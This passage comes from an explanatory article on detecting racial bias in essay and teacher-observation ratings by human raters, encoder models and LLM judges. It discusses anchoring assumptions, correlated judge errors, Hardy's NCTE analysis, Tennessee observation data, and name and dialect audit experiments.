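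*Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the study, compares three risk scores. With a score based on cost, White patients had 0.963 fewer chronic conditions than Black patients with the same score. Correcting the cost score for race reduced the difference to 0.577. With the score based on all eight measures, the difference was 0.051, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

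Boeschoten and colleagues also used the model to test the measures themselves. When they allowed cost to depend on race as well as health, they estimated that White patients cost 21.9 percent more than equally healthy Black patients. They could not have obtained this estimate by analyzing cost alone.

But "equally healthy" here means equal according to the other seven measures, which the model assumed to be comparable across races. Boeschoten and colleagues repeated the test for each measure in turn, and all eight showed a statistically significant racial difference. Each measure therefore failed a test that took the other seven to be sound. This doesn't prove that all eight are biased, since one biased measure can make fair ones look biased, as question 5 did. The largest difference, 0.453, was in the number of chronic conditions, the same measure that the study used to show that its new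 risk score was fair. (The study's text and the caption of its results table disagree about which race a positive difference favours, but not about its size.)

If the researchers had let all eight measures depend on race at once, the old problem would have returned, because they could add a constant to Black patients' health and subtract a matching amount from every measure without changing the fit. They have to assume that at least one measure does not depend on race once health is taken into account, and they need medical knowledge to justify that choice. They also assume that the measures' errors are unrelated given health, which is more plausible for a blood test and a hospital bill than for two raters' scores on the same essay.

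A similar study of essays could combine human scores with a multiple-choice writing test, course grades and a second piece of writing from another setting. If the human scores put group B further behind than all the other measures did, this would be evidence of rater bias, as long as at least one of the other measures was comparable across groups. If every measure understated group B's skill by the same amount, the bias would appear in the model as lower skill.

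### Why more raters and more data don't help

With more essays, researchers could measure the three gaps more precisely, but they would still have three equations and four unknowns. Adding raters would not solve this, because each new rater adds one equation and one unknown, that rater's bias.

Panels of language models are a tempting source of extra ratings because they are cheap. But different models tend to make the same mistakes, and a standard formula shows how much this matters. If every pair of judges has the same correlation between their errors:

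effective number of judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges. The formula gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges, which matches their estimate. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

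Other studies have found more overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one statement relates to another, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of judges from the Qwen3 family correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark, so adding more of these judges contributed almost nothing. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent when the judges used the same prompt.

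Even these figures are too optimistic for racial bias. They describe how quickly averaging reduces errors that vary from one item to the next, but averaging does not reduce a bias that the whole panel shares.

It can also be unclear whether an "error" shared by several models is really an error, because if the human labels were biased, the models could all be right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that both departed from the human labels in the same places. The possible causes included overly literal reading, similar training, reluctance to give top scores and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not separate them.

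Resnick and colleagues give an example in which shared errors make a program look more accurate than it is. Suppose human labels are correct for 90 of 100 items. A perfect program agrees with the labels on those 90. A second program, which repeats all ten human mistakes and makes ten of its own, also agrees with the labels on 90 items but is right on only 80. Agreement with the labels can't distinguish the two programs without an assumption about how a program's errors relate to the humans' errors. The paper also proves that no fixed panel size guarantees the right answer, and that a panel of three can rank two programs in the wrong order when a single rater ranks them correctly.

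Using one language model to check another has the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. A language model with the same bias as an essay scorer would likewise tend to approve its biased scores.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. For racial bias, the set would need trustworthy scores for essays from both groups. Researchers would have to justify relying on this set, as they would with any other anchor.

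### Working with an uncertain anchor

Researchers who can't justify a single anchor can still report how their conclusions change over a range of plausible assumptions. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis when the data cannot determine part of a model. One of its examples is diabetes, which doctors are less likely to diagnose in people without health insurance. Survey data on diagnoses can't show how many uninsured people have undiagnosed diabetes, so Mikhaeil and colleagues used public health research to fill in that number.

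In the example with Ana and Ben, the missing quantity is the true gap:

machine's bias = −0.1 − true gap

If outside evidence puts the true gap between −0.4 and −0.2, the machine favours group B by 0.1 to 0.3, and Ana is too harsh on group B by 0.1 to 0.3. Ben could be biased by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the evidence only narrows the true gap to between −0.4 and 0, the machine's bias could be anywhere from 0.3 in group B's favour to 0.1 against it, but Ana is still at least 0.1 too harsh.

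## A worked case: ratings of Black and White teachers

Hardy applied the hierarchical rater model (HRM) to real ratings by people and programs, grouping teachers by race. The ratings were of classroom teaching, not essays. American schools use such ratings to coach teachers and to inform decisions about pay and dismissal.

### Lessons, observers and models

The lessons come from the main study of the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE), which filmed fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics classes in about 50 schools over three years. In a longer version of the paper from 2024, Hardy describes a sample of 309 teachers. About 65 percent (roughly 200) were White and about 22 percent (roughly 68) were Black.

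The NCTE study recruited 63 human raters for their background in mathematics, and they had to pass a certification exam and attend regular calibration meetings. They scored each 7.5-minute video segment from 1 to 3 on each of the 13 items in the Mathematical Quality of Instruction rubric. At least two raters scored each lesson.

Hardy trained five encoder models on these ratings. An encoder turns text into numbers and predicts a score from them, without writing any text. The encoders read transcripts that did not indicate who was speaking. Hardy kept about a tenth of the lessons for testing. There were fewer than 1,600 transcripts in all, so the test set had at most 160 lessons, perhaps 35 of them taught by Black teachers.

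The remaining ratings came from a 2023 study by Rose Wang and Dorottya Demszky, who prompted ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in three ways. One prompt asked for a number, another added a description of each score level, and a third asked the model to reason before giving its number. Wang and Demszky chose the segments with the cleanest transcripts and labelled the speakers. This produced 7,660 ratings of 223 teachers. GPT-3.5 is now many generations old, so the results are more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to current models.

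### How well the ratings track teaching

People, encoders and GPT models all scored four of the rubric's items. The table shows how strongly each kind of rater's scores correlated with those of a randomly chosen human rater, and how generalizable the scores were. Generalizability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between teachers across lessons and raters, excluding differences in rater severity.

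| Item | Rank correlation: humans | Encoders | GPT | Generalizability: humans | Encoders | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Imprecise mathematical language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Dealing with student errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Student questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

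The human raters agreed poorly despite their training. Their ratings of teacher explanations in a single lesson depended more on differences in severity between raters (22.0 percent of the variation) than on lasting differences between teachers (11.7 percent). Removing severity leaves 78 percent of the variation, so the generalizability in the table is 11.7 ÷ 78, or 0.15.

Training on many raters averages out the raters' random errors, so the encoders' higher correlations do not mean that they judged teaching better than people did. On teacher explanations, the encoders' generalizability was zero even though their correlation was the highest of the three. Hardy suspects they had learned speech patterns that go with high ratings in general. They could hardly have identified a teacher's explanation, because they had no information about when the teacher was speaking.

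The GPT models' ratings were almost unrelated to the human ones. On teacher explanations, the models matched a human rater exactly 31 percent of the time, while two human raters matched each other 70 percent of the time. When prompted to reason first, the models matched a human rater only 15 percent of the time.

### Estimated bias by race

Hardy gave each rater a separate bias for Black and White teachers, and each rubric item a separate effect for each race. A rater's bias on an item was the rater's own bias plus the item's effect. He modeled the raters' inconsistency similarly. A negative Δφ means that a rater was harsher on Black teachers than on White teachers.

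The paper reports an average Δφ of −0.62 without specifying which raters it covers. It probably covers the three GPT models, because the next sentence is about them and, at the same point in the 2024 version, Hardy describes a negative trend for the GPT models on most items. Nothing in either version supports quoting −0.62 as the bias of the human observers. The scale is standardised, so the figure doesn't mean that Black teachers lost 0.62 points on the three-point rubric.

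The GPT models were lenient overall, with an average φ of 0.85, so they may have been lenient toward all teachers but less so toward Black teachers. Hardy says, perhaps more precisely, that the models' ratings clustered around a middle value, but less tightly for Black teachers. If so, the ratings of Black teachers were more spread out, which the average does not show. He suggests that the models were sensitive to features of African American English, but he did not test this by changing the dialect of a transcript.

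Hardy judged the GPT models less fair than the human raters on three of the four shared items. On the fourth, teacher explanations, the comparison was unclear. He judged the encoders at least as fair as the humans on all four. Across all 13 items of the rubric, the encoders were at least as fair as the humans on 11 and less fair on one, and the comparison was unclear on the other.

The encoders did worse on the item about developing mathematical generalizations from examples, where all five were biased against Black teachers. Two human raters agreed exactly on 95 percent of segments for this item, but their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was only 0.19 because nearly every segment received the same low score. Fewer than 1 percent of the training labels had the top score, and Hardy thinks the encoders learned accidental features of those few examples. If most of the high-scoring lessons happened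 to be taught by White teachers, for instance, the encoders could have learned to treat ordinary features of those teachers' speech as signs of good teaching.

Hardy also found that one human rater, who had passed the same certification exam as the others, scored Black teachers much more harshly on the items that record faults, especially the one on unclear presentation. For that item, raters were trained to ask, "What, mathematically, was the teacher trying to say?" A rater unfamiliar with African American English might answer that question differently from one who speaks it.

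An earlier analysis of these ratings may have missed such a rater. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, Xuejun Ji also tested the ratings for racial bias, using a model that combined generalizability theory with item response theory. Hardy reports that Ji used one year of lessons, which left out 43 percent of the raters, and dropped the three items that measure faults. The analysis used about 13 percent of the available data.

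Hardy also objects that Ji grouped all non-White teachers together. This seems a smaller problem, because about four in five of the Black, Asian and Hispanic teachers in the sample were Black. Leaving out the fault-finding items matters more, because those were the items on which the harsh rater stood out.

### What the estimates assume

Hardy's model draws every teacher's ability from the same bell curve, regardless of race, and he states its fairness condition for the case where true scores are independent of race. Individual teachers can still differ, so the model doesn't force the two groups' averages to be equal. But it assumes a racial difference in ability is unlikely and makes only very weak assumptions about how large a rater's bias can be. If all the raters score Black teachers lower, the model will therefore tend to attribute the gap to bias, either in the terms for individual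 raters or in the effects for each item and race. This comes close to using a true gap of zero as the anchor.

A real difference between the two groups' lessons would then appear as bias of about the same size in every rater, so the raters can still be compared with each other. The GPT models were harsher on Black teachers, relative to White teachers, than the human raters were. Whether the models were also less fair depends on the human raters' own bias.

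The same uncertainty applies to the encoders' good results. Encoders that had learned the average human rater's bias would look about as fair as that rater. They would also look fairer than the unusually harsh rater, because other raters had diluted that rater's influence on the training data. So the results are good evidence that the encoders did not add much racial bias on most items, but they do little to show that the encoders had none.

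Even the comparison between GPT models and humans could partly reflect compression. If Black teachers' lessons in the sample had higher true scores than White teachers' lessons, a program that ignored the transcripts and drew all its ratings from the same distribution would produce a negative Δφ.

### Video and transcripts

The human raters saw and heard the teachers, so they could react to a teacher's skin colour, accent or manner. The models read only transcripts. If a model treated Black and White teachers differently, the cause had to be something in the transcript.

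That could be the teacher's dialect, but the transcripts also contain the students' speech, and 41 percent of the students in the sample were Black. If Black teachers taught more Black students, a model that gave lower scores to transcripts with the students' dialect would appear biased against the teachers. Transcription quality could also differ. A transcriber unfamiliar with a dialect may mishear more of it, and the model would then score a less coherent version of a good lesson.

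Some good teaching is also missing from a transcript. A teacher who explains fractions by drawing on the board may say little more than "look at this part". A human rater watching the video can give credit for the drawing, but a model that gets only the transcript can't. If Black and White teachers differed in how much they relied on such methods, the gap between human and model ratings would differ by race, even if race and dialect had not affected either rating. A researcher could compare ratings based on the same information by having some of the human raters score the transcripts without the video.

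### Adding a model to a human observer

Hardy also estimated what would happen if a school gave its human observers help from a model. In his calculation, a person watches 15 minutes of a lesson and the model "listens" to all of it, usually another 45 minutes. He then estimates the dependability of the combined ratings, meaning the share of their variance that reflects the teacher when differences in severity also count as error. The calculation adds together the variances from the human and the model:

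dependability = teacher variance from both ÷ (teacher variance from both + error variance from both)

Suppose a human observer's ratings contain 1 unit of teacher variance and 4 units of error, so their dependability is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20. Adding a model that contributes 1 unit of teacher variance and 2 units of error raises dependability to 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. If the model instead adds 2 units of error and no teacher variance, dependability falls to 1 ÷ 7, or 0.14.

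The GPT models were close to the last case, and Hardy estimates that adding them would make human ratings less reliable. The encoders helped on eight of the 13 items, did not help on three and had an unclear effect on two. In one example, one administrator and a group of encoders, rating parts of two lessons, would produce ratings as dependable as those of two administrators who each visited five lessons, reducing the number of visits from ten to two.

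These estimates come from a formula, not from a trial in which administrators used the encoders. A consistent bias can also raise dependability, as it can other reliability figures. In the example, a model whose 1 unit of teacher variance came entirely from marking down Black teachers in every lesson would still raise dependability from 0.20 to 0.25. Any claim that a model makes ratings fairer therefore needs separate evidence. Hardy says that schools should not yet use even the encoders, with or without a human observer.

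### Student achievement as an outside check

Researchers can try to use evidence of how much teachers' students learn instead of assuming a zero gap. The usual measure is value-added, which compares students' test scores with what their earlier scores and backgrounds predict. If Black and White teachers have the same value-added but observers rate Black teachers lower, the ratings may be biased.

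In *Potential Race and Gender Biases in High-Stakes Teacher Observations*, Grissom and Bartanen applied this check to human observers in Tennessee. Their data included about 460,000 records from the 2011–12 to 2018–19 school years, each covering one teacher in one year. Principals and assistant principals carried out more than 90 percent of the observations, scoring teachers from 1 to 5. White teachers averaged 0.15 standard deviations higher than Black teachers.

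Grissom and Bartanen then controlled for experience, qualifications, and value-added based on student test scores and attendance. In the smaller sample with both value-added measures, Black teachers' ratings were still 0.14 standard deviations lower than White teachers', or about 0.08 points on the five-point scale. The controls didn't shrink the gap, because Black teachers did no worse on them. Their average test-score value-added was very similar to White teachers', and their attendance value-added was 0.30 standard deviations higher.

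Grissom and Bartanen note that noise in value-added measures can make bias look larger than it is, but this is unlikely to be a serious problem given their figures. The amount a control removes from a gap is its slope times the difference between the groups' averages on it. For test scores, that difference was close to zero, so a more precise measure would have changed little. A more precise measure for attendance would probably have made the unexplained gap larger.

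A gap of this size can affect careers. Tennessee combined observation ratings with measures of achievement into a final rating from 1 to 5. Grissom and Bartanen calculated that adding 0.14 standard deviations to Black teachers' observation ratings would have raised the final rating of 6 percent of these teachers, including 18 percent of those at the lowest level.

### Where the Tennessee gap comes from

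Black and White teachers in Tennessee mostly work in different schools. The average Black teacher's school had 65 percent Black students, compared with 17 percent for the average White teacher. Grissom and Bartanen therefore repeated the analysis with different controls, using teachers who had test-score value-added:

| Controls | Black teachers' ratings relative to White teachers' (SD) |
|---|---|
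| Experience, qualifications and test-score value-added | −0.21 |
| The same, plus characteristics of the school | −0.03 |
| The same as the first row, but comparing teachers in the same school and year | −0.13 |

The second row, where schools seem to explain almost all of the gap, relies on the assumption that the racial mix of a school's students had the same relationship with ratings for all teachers. It did not, because in schools with more Black students, Black teachers received higher ratings and White teachers received lower ones. Comparing colleagues in the same school avoids this assumption, and most of the gap returns.

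Within schools, the gap was largest where Black teachers had few Black colleagues. It was about 0.20 standard deviations where Black teachers made up less than 30 percent of the staff, and it disappeared or reversed where they were a majority. A difference in effectiveness between Black and White teachers could explain this pattern only if it varied with the racial makeup of the staff in the same way.

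Grissom and Bartanen could also separate bias from severity, because most teachers had more than one observer in a year. Adjusting for how strict each observer was left the gap almost unchanged, so Black teachers were not simply getting the strictest observers. Teachers received ratings 0.03 standard deviations higher from an observer of their own race, but this effect is much smaller than the gap.

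The students assigned to each teacher explained another part of the gap. Within the same school, Black teachers tended to get students with lower earlier scores, more absences and more suspensions. In schools where less than a quarter of the staff was Black, controlling for assigned students reduced the gap from 0.17 to 0.14 standard deviations. In schools where a quarter to half of the staff was Black, it fell from 0.09 to 0.05.

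The makeup of a teacher's class mattered more in an earlier study by Campbell and Ronfeldt (2018), which Grissom and Bartanen summarise. It used data from the Measures of Effective Teaching project, in which trained raters scored lessons and nothing important depended on the results. Black teachers received lower ratings, but the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero after Campbell and Ronfeldt accounted for the students each teacher taught. Teachers with more Black, Hispanic or low-achieving students got lower ratings even when the project had randomly assigned classes to teachers within a school. Random assignment makes it unlikely that those classes went to weaker teachers.

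Both studies could be right, because extensively trained raters with no stake in the outcome may treat teachers more evenly than a principal rating her own staff. Steinberg and Sartain (2020) found a different pattern in Chicago, where the gap remained after they controlled for value-added but disappeared when they compared teachers in the same school.

Whether Campbell and Ronfeldt's result counts as bias depends on the definition. Grissom and Bartanen count any lasting difference between a teacher's rating and the teacher's real effectiveness as bias, including the effect of being given a difficult class. Their definition is broader than rater bias, which occurs only if an observer gives different scores to equally good lessons. For example, one item in Hardy's study measures how well students question and reason. If a class asks few questions, a low score may be correct under the rubric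 even if the teacher would have earned a high one with other students.

Hardy's HRM has no term for the make-up of the class, so some of the effect it attributes to the teacher's race may come from the students instead, especially in scores from models whose input includes the students' words.

### Why achievement is an imperfect anchor

Value-added measures whether students' test scores rise more than expected, but a good observation rubric covers more, since a teacher may help students become more confident or get along better without raising their scores. Grissom and Bartanen cite research showing that teachers who raise scores are only slightly more likely to improve attendance. If White teachers were better at something that raters noticed and the controls didn't capture, an unexplained gap would not be bias. Grissom and Bartanen calculated that such a difference would have to be large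 to account for the racial gap.

Value-added could also be racially biased. It accounts for students' earlier scores and backgrounds, but not for everything that affects how fast they learn. If schools assign Black teachers students with more family disruption than their records show, those students may learn less than predicted under any teacher, which would lower their teachers' value-added scores. The true racial bias in observation ratings would then be larger than the estimate.

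Tests can also add bias. If a test underestimates what Black students know by the same amount every year, most of the error cancels, because value-added scores measure growth. The error does not cancel if it grows, for example when a state adds essays and the raters or automated scorers mark down African American English. Black teachers who teach more Black students would then seem less effective than they are, and an observer who rated them fairly would seem to favour them.

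For these reasons, achievement is more useful as one of several measures than as the single correct one. The NCTE data include value-added scores for the teachers Hardy studied. A researcher could use these scores in the HRM's estimates of ability and see how much each rater's Δφ changed. If the GPT models still looked biased and the human raters did not, the conclusion would depend less on the assumption that the groups teach equally well.

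### Errors that newer models share

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) used 16 language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate lesson transcripts from the NCTE data on seven aspects of teaching. For every pair of lessons, they checked whether each model put the two in the same order as the experts did, and in the same order as the students' gains (value-added).

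The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the experts' ratings. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not match student learning any better, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to it. Neither asking the models for reasoning nor combining their ratings measurably helped. Giving more weight to the models that did best on tests of teaching knowledge, or counting only unanimous ratings, often made the match with learning worse.

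Hardy and Kim estimate that the models share half of the variation in their errors, and they attribute much of this to similar training data. Part of the overlap may come from defining error as the part of a teacher's value-added that a model's rating fails to predict. For a given lesson, every model's rating is compared with the same value-added score. If chance makes that score unusually high, all the models will err in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common. The high correlations between the models' ratings are stronger evidence of shared judgment, since they don't depend on value-added.

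These are overall errors rather than racial gaps, but they matter for anyone repeating Hardy's analysis with newer models. If a researcher entered all 16 models as separate raters alongside two people per lesson, the models' shared judgments could dominate the HRM's estimates of the true scores. If those judgments included lower ratings for Black teachers, human raters who disagreed could appear biased in favour of Black teachers.

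## Experiments that change only the apparent race of the author

Estimates based on real ratings need an anchor because nobody knows the true gap. An experimenter can set the true gap to zero by giving graders identical work and changing only what they learn about its author. If half the graders believe that a Black student wrote an essay and the other half believe that a White student wrote it, the essay deserves the same score from both halves. The earlier equation then becomes:

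observed gap = true gap + bias = 0 + bias

Random assignment gives each version a similar mix of strict and lenient graders, so any score difference larger than chance would produce comes from the cue. Unlike double scoring, this method can detect a prejudice that every grader shares.

Human graders usually see only one version of each essay, because a teacher who saw the same essay under two names would guess the purpose of the experiment. A language model can score every essay under both labels in separate conversations, so differences between essays don't affect the comparison.

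### Teachers and "Dashawn"

David Quinn described one such experiment in Education Next (2021). He showed 1,549 American teachers a short story in a child's handwriting, supposedly by a second-grade boy describing his weekend. The boy's brother was called Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other. Teachers first rated the story without any criteria, on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level. On the next screen they rated it again using a four-level rubric about how well the writer recounted an event.

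The table shows the percentage of teachers who rated the story at grade level or above, or who chose one of the top two rubric levels.

| Teachers | Tool | "Dashawn" | "Connor" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Grade-level scale | 30.6 | 35.3 | −4.7 |
| All | Rubric | 36.4 | 37.0 | −0.6 |
| White | Grade-level scale | 30.1 | 38.1 | −8.0 |
| White | Rubric | 36.5 | 37.1 | −0.6 |
| Female | Grade-level scale | 32.1 | 39.4 | −7.3 |
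| Female | Rubric | 33.1 | 36.1 | −3.0 |

All three differences on the grade-level scale were statistically significant, but none on the rubric were. Quinn concluded that clear criteria leave less room for stereotypes. That is plausible, but the contrast between the two tools is less certain than these results suggest. With about 775 teachers per version, each difference for all teachers has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. The true difference could be from about 0 to 9 points on the grade-level scale, and from 4 points in Dashawn's favour to 5 against him on the rubric.

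Besides being clearer than the other tool, the rubric had fewer levels, covered only one aspect of the writing and always came second. Quinn chose that order so that the criteria would not influence the first rating, and he acknowledges that the number of levels may have affected the result. The experiment used a single story, so it can't show whether the bias would be larger or smaller for better writing.

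Teachers' racial attitudes, as measured by a word-sorting test and a question about warmth towards each group, did not predict how biased their grading was. Only 675 teachers produced valid results on the sorting test, so Quinn may have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result gives testing programmes little reason to think an attitude test could screen out biased raters.

Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. In *Cognitive Bias in the Rubric Evaluation of Student Performance*, Reibel (2022) had teachers grade an essay with a four-level rubric, and varied the student's implied race and a profile of the student as a learner. He found no racial bias, but the profile affected grades. All the teachers used the rubric, so the study can't show whether they would have been biased without it.

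An experiment in India used the same method to study caste rather than race, and also found a small effect. According to *First Impressions Matter*, Hanna and Linden (2012) found that teachers graded exams 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower when the exams were attributed to lower-caste children. For comparison, Quinn's difference on the grade-level scale is equivalent to about 0.13 standard deviations, if teachers' underlying judgments follow a bell curve.

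Effects as small as the Indian ones are hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a bias of 0.05 standard deviations, a researcher would need about 12,500 teachers if each graded one essay. An experiment of Quinn's size would have that chance only if the bias were about 0.14 standard deviations or larger. Having each teacher grade several essays, with the names assigned at random, would reduce the number of teachers needed.

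Teachers may also be biased in the other direction, at least in their comments. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) summarises research in which teachers, especially White ones, gave minority students more praise and less substantive criticism, partly because they feared seeming racist.

### Telling a language model about the student

Warr, Oster and Isaac (2023) tested ChatGPT 3.5, a model now many generations old, in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*. They had it score identical student writing with different descriptions of the student's race, family income and school. Scores were higher when the prompt mentioned race, but they were similar for students described as Black and White. The model gave lower scores to students described as low-income or attending public schools than to those described as affluent and attending elite private schools.

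The study interprets the second result as implicit racial bias because income and school type can imply race. But a model that associated poverty with weaker writing, regardless of the child's race, would produce the same result. A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying race and income independently, so that the model scored the same passage as the work of a poor White student, a rich Black student and so on.

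Warr and colleagues found that the model was more likely to show bias when the description of the student changed within a single chat. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one chat might therefore get different results from a researcher who starts a new chat for each essay.

A later test shows that a racial cue can mislead. In the post *GenAI is racist. Period* (2024), Warr, Punya Mishra and Nicole Oster changed one word of a passage, so that the student listened to either classical or rap music. The models gave the classical version higher scores, and the three researchers concluded that the models were racist. Readers objected that the internet is full of claims that classical music is good for the brain. In *Racist or just biased?* (2024), Warr, Mishra and Oster replaced classical music with country, which is also associated with White listeners, and the effect disappeared.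 Three of the five models scored the rap version higher than the country version and two scored it lower, with differences of 0.3 to 1.7 points out of 100.

The country music result is evidence against a simple penalty for a "Black" taste in music. It doesn't rule out racial bias, because country music may also carry a class stigma. The paper concluded that the issue was complicated.

Single examples are even weaker evidence. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade text twice, and it scored the text 1 out of 2 when the student was labeled "White" and 0 when the student was labeled "Black". He also showed that adding a space or two to a prompt could produce very different text. One pair of scores isn't enough to separate the effect of race from this instability. That would take many essays, each scored several times under each label.

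Coarse scores create the opposite problem, since a slight preference may never turn a 3 into a 4. Baldwin's *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* instead proposes having a model choose which of two students should receive an award. A forced choice can expose a preference too small to change a score, but for the same reason it may exaggerate how much the preference matters in grading.

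A student's apparent race can also change the feedback a model writes, even if the score stays the same. Tan and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, write feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays. When a label said the student was Black, the feedback contained more words such as "great", "powerful" and "experience", and fewer such as "evidence", "claim" and "unclear". The 20 words most typical of the "Black" condition rose from 1.0 to 2.9 percent of the words counted, compared with 1.4 percent when the label said White.

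Some of that increase follows from the method, because the researchers chose the 20 words from the same feedback in which they measured the increase. They then generated new feedback using only names, such as Lakisha and Emily, to signal race, and found smaller and less consistent effects. The new feedback was a fairer test of the word list, but the names were also a weaker racial cue, so it's unclear which explains the drop.

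The choice of cue also matters outside education. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race to three models, including GPT-5.2, through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The models then gave health, salary or legal advice. Names produced almost no average difference in the advice given to Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the difference also depended on the cue.

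### Changing the language of the work

Dialect experiments change the text itself. The researcher writes each text in both standard English and African American English and tries to keep the meaning the same. Unlike name experiments, these experiments rely on the assumption that both versions deserve the same score.

Writing convincing pairs is difficult. UPchieve, a tutoring charity, planned to translate tutoring transcripts into African American English and Spanglish and compare the scores, but gave up because the models it used produced stereotyped or outdated dialect (*Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*). Tonneau and colleagues later used GPT-5 nano for the same kind of translation and had a native speaker review the results.

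UPchieve instead had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus estimate students' maths scores from real transcripts, then compared the estimates with the students' results on a standardised test. This study used the test as an anchor rather than changing only the students' apparent race. UPchieve found no significant racial differences and took this as a sign that the models were not biased. But its test statistics imply that the comparison included only about 46 sessions, split among five racial categories. A study that small could easily miss a large bias, and UPchieve warns against treating the results as definitive.

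*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of names and dialect. Törnberg had 19 models, up to GPT-5, answer yes-or-no questions about short texts. In one experiment he changed only the name of the person described, and in the other he rewrote texts in African American English, using features such as "ain't", double negatives and dropped forms of "to be".

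The models were 3 percentage points more likely to call a person hireable when the name was Black rather than White, but 31 points less likely when the writing was in African American English rather than standard English. They were 6 points less likely to call people with Black names self-disciplined, and 15 points less likely to say so of writers who used the dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the kind of name discrimination that auditors look for, but have largely not addressed dialect bias.

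The largest dialect gap, 77 points, was for whether a text sounded professional. Törnberg says the difference has no linguistic basis, but it could still accurately reflect many employers' expectation of standard English. The 18-point gap for intelligence is harder to defend, since dialect is no evidence of intelligence. These were not grading tasks, and most of the dialect results were based on introductions from only 15 pairs of texts.

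### When style is part of the score

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how writing style affects actual grading, though they did not test race or African American English. They wrote 20 good answers in each of mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made separate versions of every answer with grammar errors, informal language and non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored all the versions from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

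Both models nevertheless took points off the rewritten essays:

| Change to the essay | Average points lost, Llama | Average points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal language had a reported effect size of 4.25. This figure is the average penalty divided by how much the penalty varied, so it is large mainly because nearly every essay lost about two points. Qwen's penalty for grammar errors is consistent with six of the 20 essays losing one point each.

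In mathematics and programming, only one of 12 comparisons was significant. Qwen took 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing, but one such result among 12 could easily be chance. The lack of other penalties does not show that the models graded mathematics fairly, because they gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks and their scores had almost no correlation with the human scores.

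Whether a penalty counts as bias depends on the rubric, as with the science answer in African American English. A lower mathematics score for writing "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" would be rater bias, and so would a lower programming score if the code is identical and only the explanation changes. But the Texas rubric would justify a lower essay score for grammar errors.

Jadhav and colleagues' prompt excluded style, so equally good arguments should have received equal scores. But rewriting an argument in slang may also make it vaguer or remove the words that connect its reasons. The human scores were set for each question, not for each rewritten essay, so they can't show whether people would have found the arguments equally good. Some of the two-point penalty could reflect real damage to the essays. It seems unlikely that all of it does, because the changes were meant to be small,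 but the experiment can't show how much.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added spelling errors and varied the vocabulary and sentence structure in responses to an assessment that was not meant to measure writing, so none of these changes should affect the score.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by having speakers of the dialect check the pairs. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of models that score the quality of text, converted standard English into African American English using rules that three speakers of the dialect had helped to validate on more than 2,500 sentence pairs. Such checks support the claim that the conversion preserved the meaning, though converted text can still sound unnatural.

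Rule-based rewrites may also understate the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites an experiment in which rule-based rewrites lowered models' performance on reasoning questions much less than human rewrites did. Either the human rewrites were more authentic or the people who wrote them changed other things besides the dialect.

### What a name experiment can miss

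Names signal class as well as race. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), ten volunteers rated 30 names and identified the intended race every time. They also judged the person to have lower socioeconomic status in 56 percent of their ratings of Black-coded names and in none of their ratings of White-coded names. A teacher who marks down "Dashawn" may therefore be reacting to assumed poverty. The student loses the same points either way, so this matters more for explaining why the grading was unfair than for deciding whether it was.

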